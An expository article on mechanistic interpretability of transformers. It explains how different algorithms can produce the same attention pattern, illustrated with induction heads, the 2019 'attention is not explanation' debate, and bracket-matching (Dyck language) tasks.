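# Alternative algorithms behind similar attention patterns, and how to rule them out

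## What an attention pattern shows

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Information moves between positions only through the model's attention heads. At each position, a head takes a weighted average of information from that position and the ones before it. Researchers can record these weights and draw them as a grid called the head's attention pattern, which has one row per position. Each row sums to 1.

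Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks, often start from this grid. They see where a head attends, propose a step-by-step procedure that would explain it (a hypothesised algorithm), and conclude that the model uses that procedure. This inference is weaker than it seems, because different procedures can produce the same pattern, or patterns too similar to tell apart by eye. This can happen because of how a head computes its pattern and how much other computation takes place around the head.

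### The formula for one head

Write $x_j$ for the vector of numbers that the model holds at position $j$. A head has four matrices of learned weights: $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. At position $i$ it multiplies $x_i$ by $W_Q$ to get a query, and it multiplies the vector at every position $j$ up to and including $i$ by $W_K$ to get a key. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length $d$, gives a score. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each one by the total for its row:

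$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}$$

Scores of 2, 0 and 0, for instance, become one weight of about 0.79 and two of about 0.11. The table $A$ is the attention pattern. The head uses it to build what it writes at position $i$:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The attention heads in a layer run in parallel, and the layer's output is the sum of their outputs (*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, 2024).

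The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ appear only in the first line, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ only in the second. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) builds its analysis on this split. The query-key part of a head, called the QK circuit, determines how much the head attends to each position. The value-output part, called the OV circuit, determines what the head writes at the current position, given that attention pattern. To show that the two can be studied separately, Elhage and colleagues describe running a model once to record every attention pattern, then again with those patterns frozen. In a small transformer with only attention layers, the second run computes a linear function of the input tokens, and all that remains to explain is what information the heads move.

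A head can give a position a large weight and still move little information from it. When nothing in the text matches a head's query, the head often puts its weight on a default position, such as the first token, where the value vector $W_V x_j$ is small. Elhage and colleagues therefore also draw patterns with each weight scaled by the length of the value vector at that position.

### The residual stream

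The vector $x_j$ starts as a stored vector for the token at position $j$. Each attention layer and each MLP layer takes the vector as input and adds its output back, and the running sum is called the residual stream. The MLP layers are small feed-forward networks that work on one position at a time. After the last layer, a matrix turns the sum into one number per vocabulary token, called the token's logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

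The residual stream has hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions, while a single head often reads from and writes to subspaces of only 64 or 128. Heads can therefore write information to separate subspaces, where it stays until a later layer removes it. By the middle of a deep model, the vector at a position can hold a lot of information about other positions.

A head can read what heads in earlier layers wrote to this shared vector. If the later head's query or key depends on an earlier head's output, the earlier head changes where the later one attends. If the later head's value depends on that output, the earlier head changes what information gets passed along. In the second case, the two heads act like a single extra head whose pattern is the product of their two patterns. For example, two heads that each attend one position back can together carry information from two positions back,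 though neither pattern has any weight there.

### The usual inference

Suppose a text contains the tokens A B and, later, another A. At the second A, a certain head puts most of its weight on B, and the model then predicts B. This suggests that the head matched the current token to its earlier occurrence and copied the token that came next. Heads that do this are called induction heads, and they are probably the best understood components in any language model.

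Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define induction heads by two behaviours on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token (prefix matching), and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Prefix matching depends on the query-key part of the head and copying on the value-output part, so an attention pattern can provide evidence only about prefix matching. In practice, people often test only for prefix matching, usually with a score that averages attention weights. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that a high score is enough to identify an induction head, because nearly all heads copy to some degree and copying therefore distinguishes them less clearly.

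In the small models that Elhage and colleagues took apart, the work needs two heads in two layers:

1. An earlier head looks one position back from every token and writes there which token came before. At B's position it records "the previous token was A".
2. At the second A, the induction head forms a query for A. Its keys come from the record that the earlier head left, so the key at B matches.
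3. The weight goes to B, and the value-output part writes B's identity into the stream at the second A, which raises B's logit.

So "the head matches and copies" is several claims at once:

- Where the head looks: at the second A, most of the weight is on B.
- Why it looks there: the token before B is the same as the current token.
- What it moves: the identity of B.
- What later layers do with this: they let it through to the output, or build on it.
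- Whether the output depends on it: without this head, the model would predict B less well.

Of the items on the list, the attention pattern directly shows only where the head attends, and even that takes some summarising. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reports replacing an induction head's actual attention scores with an idealised rule, in which the head attends to exact matches if there are any and otherwise to the first token. The rule recovered about 65% of the loss in prediction quality that removing the head caused. Letting the rule match on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%.

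Observers most easily go wrong about why a head attends to a token. A rival algorithm is a different procedure that predicts the same observations so far, and the induction head has a simple one. Many heads in one-layer models attend to any earlier token that would plausibly come next, based on general statistics of the language, and copy it. In ordinary prose where "Mr" precedes "Dursley" more than once, such a head may well attend to "Dursley" from the next "Mr", just as an induction head does, but without matching that "Mr" to an earlier one. Olsson and colleagues therefore test on random tokens, where no token is a plausible successor to any other, so a head that still finds B must be using the repetition.

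Sometimes the tokens in an attention pattern give no clue to why a head links them. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase about having a laugh, with a weight of 0.87. The text was about a trip to Zambia. An earlier head had written Zambia-related information into the residual stream at that "a", and the later head tends to link a place with something that does not belong with it. When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell to 0.08.

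An attention pattern also doesn't show what information a head moves. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a small number of heads that score well on prefix matching but negatively on copying. These heads attend to the same token an induction head would, but they lower that token's logit. This seems to be a serious problem for the view that the attention score is enough to identify an induction head, at least in large models.

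An attention pattern doesn't show what later layers do with a head's output. The same paper describes a head that attends from a sentence in one language to the matching word in another, but doesn't always directly raise the logit of the right translation. The paper's guess is that later layers process the head's output further. The pattern also doesn't show whether the model's output depends on the head, since a head can have a clear pattern and contribute little, or do a job that another head would do if it were removed.

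### Other ways to look inside

To determine the rest of the list, researchers need other measurements, and they need to know beforehand what each candidate algorithm predicts. An algorithm's signature is the result that a given method of analysis should show if that algorithm is at work. On repeated random tokens, the signature of induction in the attention pattern is weight on the token after the earlier match, which the plausible-successor algorithm does not predict. On ordinary prose, the two algorithms can have the same signature.

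Three methods come up again and again.

**Ablation** removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with an average, to see what the model loses. Olsson and colleagues zeroed the output of one head at a time while keeping all attention patterns frozen. In small attention-only models, induction heads appeared to account for almost all of the ability to predict later tokens better than earlier ones. They did not run these ablations on their largest models, and they describe the evidence that induction heads are the main source of this ability in small models with MLP layers as only suggestive.

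**Activation patching** replaces an internal activation with the one from another input and measures the change in output. Copying activations from a normal prompt into a run on a corrupted prompt shows which ones restore the behaviour, and copying from the corrupted prompt into a normal run shows which ones break it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) treats these as tools for different situations.

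A **probe** is a small classifier trained to read some quantity from the model's internal activations. If a linear probe does well, the information is linearly accessible at that point (*Through the Bottleneck*, 2026), but this doesn't show whether the model uses it.

### Two questions that are easy to confuse

There is a well-known dispute about whether attention explains anything, and it concerns a different question: can different patterns give the same output?

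Jain and Wallace (2019) reported in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights can very often be changed with little effect on the prediction. Their models were mostly BiLSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text in both directions, with one attention layer on top. For one negative film review, the trained weights highlighted the word "waste". Jain and Wallace constructed another set of weights that highlighted "was" instead, and the prediction stayed at 0.01, firmly negative. Shuffling the weights at random moved the prediction by a median of 0.006. They argued that the weights should not be read as a reason for the output, since "waste" and "was" cannot both be the word responsible.

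Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that no trained model had produced the substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text, without using the component that normally computes them. Some of the tasks also hardly needed attention. Forcing all weights to be equal lowered the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) on a news dataset only from 0.964 to 0.960. Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models to give the usual predictions with unusual weights. This worked on the classification tasks, though the new weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had. They were also mostly less useful to a simpler network, which scored 0.700 on film reviews with the new weights and 0.905 with the originals. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied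 the training method to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the method failed to produce different weights on those tasks.

All of this holds the output fixed and varies the attention pattern. One can also hold the pattern fixed, vary the rest of the model, and ask whether different algorithms can produce the same pattern. The 2019 dispute does not bear on that question, because even if Jain and Wallace were entirely wrong and every output went with exactly one set of attention weights, two models could still compute those weights with different algorithms.

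Induction heads may produce the same attention pattern in more than one way. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of another mechanism in the language model GPT-2. An earlier head attends from the second A to the first A and copies that token's position back to the second A. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. This puts the weight on B, as matching on the preceding token does. An explanation is identifiable when it is the only one consistent with the available evidence. Weight on B is consistent with at least these two mechanisms, so it does not show which one the head uses.

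## Why one attention pattern fits many computations

The formula for an attention head explains how two different mechanisms can put the same weight on B, as they may in GPT-2. Several steps lead from a model's weights to its attention pattern, and at every step many different starting values give the same result. Some of these alternatives change the numbers inside the head without changing what the model does on any text, while others could allow a different algorithm.

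### Queries and keys in other coordinates

Take any invertible matrix $M$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns. Multiply the query weights by $M$ and the key weights by the inverse transpose of $M$, written $M^{-\top}$. The dot product of query and key becomes

$$(M W_Q x_i)\cdot(M^{-\top} W_K x_j) = (W_Q x_i)^\top M^\top M^{-\top}\, W_K x_j = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)$$

$M$ cancels, so the scores stay the same on every text, as does everything the model computes from them. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) gives this as a short lemma. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) extends it to heads that add a constant vector (a bias) to each query and key, as long as the biases change in the same way.

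In the simplest case, $M$ multiplies by a number. If that number is 2, every query doubles in length, every key halves, and the scores stay the same. But the gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a small change in the weights, do change: the gradient for the query weights halves and the gradient for the key weights doubles. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that a ranking of heads by gradient size can therefore differ between two models that compute the same function.

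$M$ contains $d^2$ numbers, so *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts $d^2$ degrees of freedom in a head that training cannot determine. For a head dimension of 64, that is 4,096. If the residual stream has 512 dimensions, the head has 65,536 query and key weights, so about 6% of their degrees of freedom are redundant. Many recent models have less redundancy because they use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. The rotations come between $M$ and its inverse, so most choices of $M$ no longer cancel, although an $M$ that only multiplies by a single number still does.

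These changes only alter the coordinate system in which the head compares the same properties of the same tokens. A single coordinate of a query vector therefore has no fixed meaning, and researchers should instead interpret the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, which $M$ does not change. *The Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (2026) supports this with a theorem about stacks of attention layers. For almost all settings of the weights, the function that the stack computes determines these products (the score matrices), but it never determines how each one splits into queries and keys.

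### What drops out of the softmax

Adding a constant $c$ to every score in a row multiplies each exponential in that row, and their sum, by $e^c$. This factor cancels when each exponential is divided by the sum, so scores of 7, 5 and 5 give the same weights as 2, 0 and 0.

Constants of this sort turn up in real heads. With biases $b_Q$ and $b_K$, the dot product expands to

$$(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) + b_Q\cdot(W_K x_j) + (W_Q x_i)\cdot b_K + b_Q\cdot b_K$$

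The last two terms don't contain $j$, so they are the same for every position the head could attend to and drop out. The key bias therefore has no effect on the attention pattern. The term with the query bias remains, and it favors some tokens regardless of the current token.

This too is relabelling as far as the model's behaviour is concerned, but it can mislead a researcher who reads the scores directly. A term that depends only on the query could track something real, such as how rare the current token is. A probe trained on the scores might well detect it, even though the softmax discards it and no later layer can get it from this head. Because such a term can differ between rows, scores in different rows also have no common scale. Elhage and colleagues say they have no clearly right solution to this problem.

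An attention pattern doesn't show how large the underlying scores were. Scores of 5, 5 and 5 give three equal weights, and so do scores of 0, 0 and 0. An even row can therefore occur when every token matches the query strongly or when none does.

### Changes that the tested texts can't reveal

Researchers can test a head on only some of the possible texts, and different algorithms can produce the same attention pattern on all the texts tested. Suppose every test text has four tokens, and the second is always the only comma. One head gives a score of 5 to the second token and 0 to the others. Another gives 5 to commas, wherever they are, and 0 to other tokens. From the last token, both put $e^5/(e^5+3)$, or about 98%, of their weight on the second token of every test text. A head that gives 2.5 for being second and 2.5 for being a comma does the same, as does a head with any other split that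 adds up to 5.

The heads' attention patterns differ when the comma is the third token. The position head still attends to the second token, the comma head attends to the third, and the half-and-half head puts about 46% of its attention on each.

In general, a change $\Delta$ to the score matrix leaves the attention pattern on the tested texts unchanged if, within each row $i$ of the pattern, $x_i^\top \Delta\, x_j$ has the same value for every $j$. In the example, the heads differ only in how they treat a token that is either a comma or in second position, but not both, and the test texts contain no such token.

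Better texts can resolve this ambiguity, though no text can reveal $M$. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) proves a strong version of this claim for a simplified attention layer in which each head reads from its own separate subspace. Well-chosen inputs then determine every head, except for the order of the heads. With a single-token input, the attention weight must be 1, so the output reveals what the head does with that token. Two-token inputs then reveal the scores. Researchers have less control over a head's inputs in a deep language model. A head in layer 20 reads residual stream vectors that 19 layers have already modified, so choosing a text controls those vectors only indirectly. Properties also tend to occur together in ordinary text, as being second and being a comma do in the example.

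Different algorithms in the earlier layers can also lead to the same attention pattern. A score depends on $x_i$ and $x_j$, but the score matrix doesn't determine how the model computed those vectors. If two sets of earlier layers compute the same property by different steps, a later head that uses the property has the same attention pattern on every text, so testing more texts can't distinguish the two algorithms by that pattern.

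### One pattern, four outputs

On the value-output side, the room for rivals is much larger. Take a head that puts weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 on the tokens A, B and C. To keep things simple, let its output go straight to the logits of four tokens, A to D, and let the value-output map $W_O W_V$ be one of these:

| What the map does | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies each letter | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
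| Negates each letter | −0.1 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Shifts each letter to the next (D goes to nothing) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Outputs zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The copying head favours B. The negating head makes B the least likely of the four tokens. The shifting head favours C, even though it gave C only a tenth of its attention weight, and the last head has no effect. The attention scores do not depend on $W_V$ or $W_O$, so if the earlier layers are the same, the four heads have identical attention patterns on every text.

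The value and output matrices can also be relabelled. Multiplying $W_V$ by an invertible matrix and $W_O$ by its inverse leaves the head's output unchanged, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) sets out, and rotary encoding does not prevent this. The product $W_O W_V$ is different in each of the four maps, so they are not relabellings of one another.

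In trained models, the separation between the two parts of a head has visible side effects. Elhage and colleagues found that if one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The head attends to "keep" from either "in" or "at", but its output depends only on "keep", so it promotes both "mind" and "bay" in each case. A high attention weight from "in" to "keep" is therefore equally consistent with the correct continuation, "mind", and the incorrect one, "bay".

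One can examine the value-output map directly, but summaries of it can also miss differences between heads. Elhage and colleagues use eigenvalues, the factors by which a map scales the directions it leaves in place. A copying map has positive eigenvalues, and by this measure 10 of the 12 heads in one of their one-layer models copy. In the table, the copying map has only eigenvalues of 1 and the negating map only −1. The shifting map and the zero map both have only zeros, so eigenvalues don't distinguish a head that promotes the next letter from one that does nothing.

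### Different weights, same output

Conversely, a head can produce the same output with different attention weights. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proved this by counting dimensions.

If the token at position $j$ got all the attention weight, the head would output $t_j = W_O W_V x_j$. The head's actual output at a position is the average of these vectors, weighted by that position's row of the attention pattern. Because the value vectors have only $d$ dimensions, all the $t_j$ lie in a space of at most $d$ dimensions. If $d$ is 64 and the text has 512 tokens, matching the head's output imposes at most 64 independent conditions on the 512 weights. The weights must also sum to 1, which adds one more condition, so they can still change in at least 447 independent directions without affecting the output.

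Because weights can't be negative, there is a limit to how far they can move along each of the 447 directions, but no direction is ruled out. The softmax makes every weight strictly positive, so the weights can always move some distance in any of these directions before one reaches zero.

A toy case shows how much the limit can vary. Let the head dimension be 1, and let three tokens contribute the numbers 1, 2 and 3. Weights of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) give an output of 2. Moving the weights along $(1, -2, 1)$, the only free direction, changes neither the output nor the sum of the weights. The weights can move from (0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0, 0.5), so the middle token can get all of the weight or none of it with the same output. If the weights start at (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the output is 1.03, and the weight on the first token can only vary between 0.97 and 0.985 before one of the small weights reaches zero.

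So a sharp attention pattern often can't change much without changing the result, but this depends on which token has most of the weight. In the example, the middle token can be replaced even when it has nearly all the weight, because an average of the other two gives the same result, but no average of the others can replace the first token.

Brunner and colleagues analyzed BERT, an older language model in which every position attends to every other. In models where each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, the row at position $i$ has $i$ weights. With 64 dimensions, the count therefore doesn't guarantee any free directions up to position 65, but it guarantees at least 35 at position 100.

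They also proposed a remedy, effective attention, which removes from each row the component that has no effect on the output. In BERT, ordinary and effective weights were identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens and became less correlated as the texts got longer. BERT's middle layers appear to attend heavily to a special token that separates segments of text, but this peak disappeared from the effective weights, so it had not affected the heads' output.

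Effective weights can be negative, which makes them awkward to read as shares of attention. In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) project the weights slightly differently, so that each row still sums to 1, and say they have proved that the results are never negative. The toy case is a counterexample, because their projection turns (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) into roughly (0.82, 0.33, −0.15). The projection still picks one representative from all the rows that give the same output, and that is the part of their argument that matters here.

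A better objection to Brunner and colleagues is that they didn't ask whether the head could produce the substitute weights that would give the same output. In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) point out that the head computes its whole table of scores from queries and keys. If these have 64 dimensions, the table has a rank of at most 64, and many substitute patterns for a 512-token text would need scores of higher rank. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than Brunner and colleagues had suggested, though still not unique in general. They suggest making the keys smaller, or the value vectors as large as the token vectors, and report that such changes did not hurt performance on text classification.

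Training narrows the options further. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences in which the next token depended on three groups of four earlier positions. Several combinations of attention weights and value maps fit this task equally well, but training consistently arrived at the sparse solution, in which each head attends to one group. It did so in stages, with all the heads first attending to the most important group. When the groups overlapped, several sparse solutions could exist, and the starting weights could influence which one a model learned. A proof that alternatives exist is therefore weak evidence about how often real models use them.

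### The 2019 dispute

Jain and Wallace debated the same converse problem with Wiegreffe and Pinter, but for trained classifiers. Jain and Wallace held that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

To test the first, Jain and Wallace compared the ranking of words by attention weight with a ranking by gradient, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, tau averaged 0.37 for their BiLSTM models, compared with 0.65 for a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer. They suspected that the BiLSTM caused the gap. By the time the model applies attention, the vector at "waste" may contain information from the whole review, so a weight on that vector isn't really a weight on the word.

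For the second test, Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights and also ran an optimiser that looked for weights as different as possible from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of its original value (0.05 for question answering). The difference, measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, often came close to its maximum of about 0.69. The clearest exception was detecting diabetes from hospital discharge notes. When a patient had diabetes, moving the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words strongly indicated the diagnosis. Jain and Wallace conceded that the attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the substitute weights, and that a prediction can have more than one good explanation.

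Wiegreffe and Pinter found the first test convincing but objected to the second. An average film review in the dataset has 179 tokens, and the model reduces their weighted average to a single number, so it makes sense that many sets of weights give the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter saw attention as providing one possible explanation. To see how much attention weights vary anyway, they also trained eight models that differed only in their random initialization. For patients without diabetes, the weights already varied a lot between these ordinary models, which made the variation that Jain and Wallace had engineered seem less remarkable.

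Their most informative experiment was the one in which they trained whole models to have unusual weights. A setting in the training objective controlled how hard to push the weights away from the originals:

| Task | F1, original model | F1, moderately different weights | F1, maximally different weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.885 |
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.643 |

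The moderately different weights have an average divergence of about 0.4 from the originals, and the maximally different ones about 0.69. On film reviews, a trained model can therefore have attention weights that are almost as different as possible and lose less than two points of F1. This seems better evidence for Jain and Wallace than anything in their own paper, since it answers the objection that no trained model would behave this way. On the diabetes task, pushing the weights away from the originals in the same way ruins the model. Wiegreffe and Pinter interpreted the results to mean that attention is easy to manipulate in some tasks, but that the original experiments had considerably exaggerated how easy. They agreed that the result should give pause to anyone looking for the one true explanation in attention weights.

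Naim and Asher suggest that the results differ between tasks because a favourable review may contain several passages, any one of which would be enough to classify it. If so, weights are easy to swap on film reviews partly because the reviews are redundant.

Later work mostly moved away from arguing about the weights. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) describe how researchers came to distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which correctly predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model. They credit Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) with turning faithfulness into testable criteria, one of which is that two models that compute the same function should have the same explanation. Explanations that rely on single coordinates of a query fail this criterion because of $M$. Attention weights on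 film reviews nearly fail it too, because the predictions of Wiegreffe and Pinter's models were so similar.

### How much a pattern counts as evidence

None of this makes attention patterns worthless as evidence. Their value depends on which rival one has in mind. For two hypothesised algorithms $H_1$ and $H_2$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid \text{pattern})}{P(H_2 \mid \text{pattern})} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(\text{pattern} \mid H_1)}{P(\text{pattern} \mid H_2)}$$

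The last factor is the likelihood ratio. If $H_1$ and $H_2$ both predict a pattern with the same near certainty, observing that pattern doesn't favor $H_1$ over $H_2$.

Let $H_1$ be the standard match-and-copy account of an induction head. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration:

| Observation | Rival | Probability under induction | Probability under the rival | Likelihood ratio | Induction, starting from 50% |
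|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a novel, weight on "Dursley" from a later "Mr" | Attends to plausible next tokens | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 53% |
| On repeated random tokens, weight on B | Attends to plausible next tokens | 0.9 | 0.02 | 45 | 98% |
| On repeated random tokens, weight on B | Finds the earlier A and shifts its position forward by one | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 50% |
| On repeated random tokens, weight on B | Finds B in the same way but lowers its logit | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 50% |

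The last three rows describe the same observation, which nearly rules out the first rival but provides no evidence for or against the other two. The claim that "the attention pattern supports induction" is therefore incomplete until one specifies which rival induction is being compared with.

Arguments about training bear on the prior odds, the first factor on the right of the equation. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that no trained model had produced Jain and Wallace's substitute weights, in effect arguing that the rival had low prior odds. Their own experiment then showed that training on film reviews could produce similar weights, at least when that was the goal. Yüksel and colleagues' result points the other way, since ordinary training on their task repeatedly produced the sparse solution. Such evidence can make a rival unlikely even when the rival predicts exactly the same attention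 pattern, but it has to come from outside the pattern.

Looking at more texts of the same kind adds only limited evidence. Ten passages from the novel, each with a ratio of 1.125, would multiply to about 3.2 only if the passages were independent. A head that attends to plausible next tokens will make the same choice whenever "Dursley" is a plausible continuation of "Mr", so the tenth passage adds little to the first. In the last two rows, the ratio stays at 1 however many random sequences the researcher tries, so the researcher has to measure B's logit to tell a head that raises it from one that lowers it.

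## Bracket matching and the stack hypothesis

Bracket matching is a small task in which one attention pattern strongly suggests one algorithm, but many trained models do well without that pattern. Each text is a string of brackets that must close in the right order, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. The set of valid strings is called a Dyck language. Dyck languages differ in their number of bracket types, $k$, and some also have a maximum depth, $D$. The depth at a position is the number of brackets still open after it, so the depths in "[()]" are 1, 2, 1 and 0.

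The textbook algorithm for matching brackets uses a stack, a list that changes only at its top. It adds each open bracket to the top and removes the top one when a closing bracket arrives. The bracket on top is the last unmatched open bracket, and it determines which closing bracket may come next. After "([]", the stack holds only "(", so the next token can be ")" or a new open bracket, but not "]". With one bracket type, a model only needs to count the unmatched open brackets, but with two or more it must also identify the type of the last one.

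### Reading a stack from the attention pattern

In *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020) trained two-layer transformers with four heads per layer on strings of up to 50 brackets to predict which brackets could come next. In one version, every string began with an extra start symbol, and a second-layer head put nearly all of its attention weight on the last unmatched open bracket, or on the start symbol if no bracket was open. For example, at the "]" in "([])", it attended to "(", which is on top of the stack after "]" closes "[". Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that the network's computations resemble those of a stack.

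To measure the resemblance, they called a model compatible with a stack on a given string if, from every closing bracket, at least one head attended most to the bracket that would be on top of the stack. They excluded closing brackets that complete a balanced stretch. The version with the start symbol was perfectly compatible at the lengths it had trained on. On longer strings, compatibility and accuracy fell together, with a correlation of about 0.9 or more.

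The version without the start symbol is a counterexample from the same experiment. With two bracket types and strings of 40 to 50 brackets, its accuracy was close to perfect even though its compatibility was almost zero. A defender of the stack reading could reply that this model learned something that works only on short strings, since it got 14.5% right on strings of 76 to 100 brackets, compared with 93.3% for the version with the start symbol.

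Theory also supported the stack hypothesis. In *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) constructed a two-layer transformer by hand. The first layer attends evenly to all tokens, averaging +1 for each open bracket and −1 for each closing one, which gives the depth divided by the position. The second layer uses the depth to find the matching open bracket. This construction shows that a transformer can implement the stack-like pattern, but it doesn't show that trained transformers do.

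### Solving the task with even attention

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved that a two-layer transformer can also generate a Dyck language with uniform attention in both layers. Its second-layer head adds up all the brackets, and the matched pairs cancel.

Take the prefix "([]", with a start token in front. From "]", the head gives each of the four tokens a weight of 1/4. The first layer has already recorded each bracket's type and depth, so the value-output part can use a separate direction for each combination of the two. A closing bracket writes the negative of what its open bracket writes, and the start token writes nothing:

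| Token | Weight | Round bracket at depth 1 | Square bracket at depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| ( | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| [ | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| ] | 1/4 | 0 | −1/4 |
| Sum | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |

Only the open round bracket remains. A normalisation step (LayerNorm) rescales the sum to length 1, and the MLP layer uses the result to determine that the model may close a round bracket. Adding more matched pairs doesn't change the result. After "([][][]", each weight is 1/8 and the sum is 1/8, which LayerNorm rescales to 1.

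If several brackets are open, several directions remain. The vector at the last token contains the current depth, so the MLP can select the direction for that depth. In the stack-like solution, the head selects the right bracket by attending to it, but here the MLP selects it after the head has finished, so the selection doesn't appear in the attention pattern.

The tally is reliable because opening and closing brackets alternate at any one depth, so at most one opening bracket per depth can be unmatched. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) uses the same fact in a program that recognises bounded-depth Dyck languages by keeping separate counts for each depth and bracket type.

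Uniform attention needs the start token. Without it, the head would compute the same average for "(" and "((", although the second string needs two closing brackets. Wen and colleagues also checked that training can find such solutions. Their models with attention fixed to be uniform reached more than 99% accuracy.

### The balance condition

Even attention is only one of many patterns that work. Let $e_{\text{open}}$ and $e_{\text{close}}$ be the first layer's outputs at an open bracket and at its matching closing bracket. Let $e_q$ and $e_{q'}$ be its outputs at any two closing brackets after which something is still open. These are the positions the head attends from. Wen and colleagues call a model balanced if, for all such choices,

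$$(e_{\text{open}} - e_{\text{close}})^\top\, W_K^\top W_Q\, (e_q - e_{q'}) = 0$$

The condition requires the gap between the scores of an open bracket and its partner to be the same no matter which closing bracket attends to them. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, a constant gap means a constant ratio of weights. If the open bracket always gets three times the weight of its partner, for example, the pair still cancels when the partner's value vector is three times as long and points the opposite way. Each bracket type and depth can have its own ratio, and the condition doesn't restrict how the head divides its weight among pairs. A very wide range of attention patterns therefore satisfies it.

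Wen and colleagues prove that a model needs balance in order to predict optimally on strings of every length. Their argument inserts matched pairs into a prefix:

1. Take a prefix that ends in a closing bracket and still has an open bracket. Let $v$ be the sum that the head computes there, before normalisation.
2. Insert $\beta$ copies of a matched pair somewhere in the prefix. The correct prediction stays the same, but the sum becomes $v + \beta s$, where $s$ is what one pair contributes.
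3. Normalisation rescales this to length 1. If $s$ is not zero, then as $\beta$ grows,

$$\frac{v + \beta s}{\lVert v + \beta s \rVert} \longrightarrow \frac{s}{\lVert s \rVert}$$

4. The limit doesn't depend on $v$, and only $v$ contained the type of the last unmatched bracket. With enough inserted pairs, the model would make nearly the same prediction for a prefix that needs ")" as for one that needs "]". So $s$ must be zero.

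If $s$ is zero, the two weighted value vectors in a pair are equal and opposite. The lengths of the value vectors then fix the ratio of the two weights, so the ratio is the same wherever the head attends from, which is the balance condition.

The theorem assumes that the model has two layers, that every bracket's value vector survives normalisation, and that the first layer is "minimal", meaning that its output at a position depends only on the bracket's type and depth. Minimality rules out stack-like attention on some inputs. In "()([]", both round open brackets have depth 1, so their first-layer vectors are identical and a second-layer head must give them equal weight, whereas a stack-like head would put all its weight on the second one. Wen and colleagues argue that dropping minimality can only add solutions. That is enough to show that solutions without a stack-like pattern exist, but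 it doesn't show that a model with access to positions must be balanced.

The proof that balance is also sufficient needs a six-layer MLP after the attention head, and a normalisation step that acts on the head's output alone. A standard GPT model normalises only after the head's output is added to the residual stream, so the remaining 1/4 or 1/8 isn't rescaled by itself and shrinks as the string gets longer. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their construction generally fails at unlimited length in such models.

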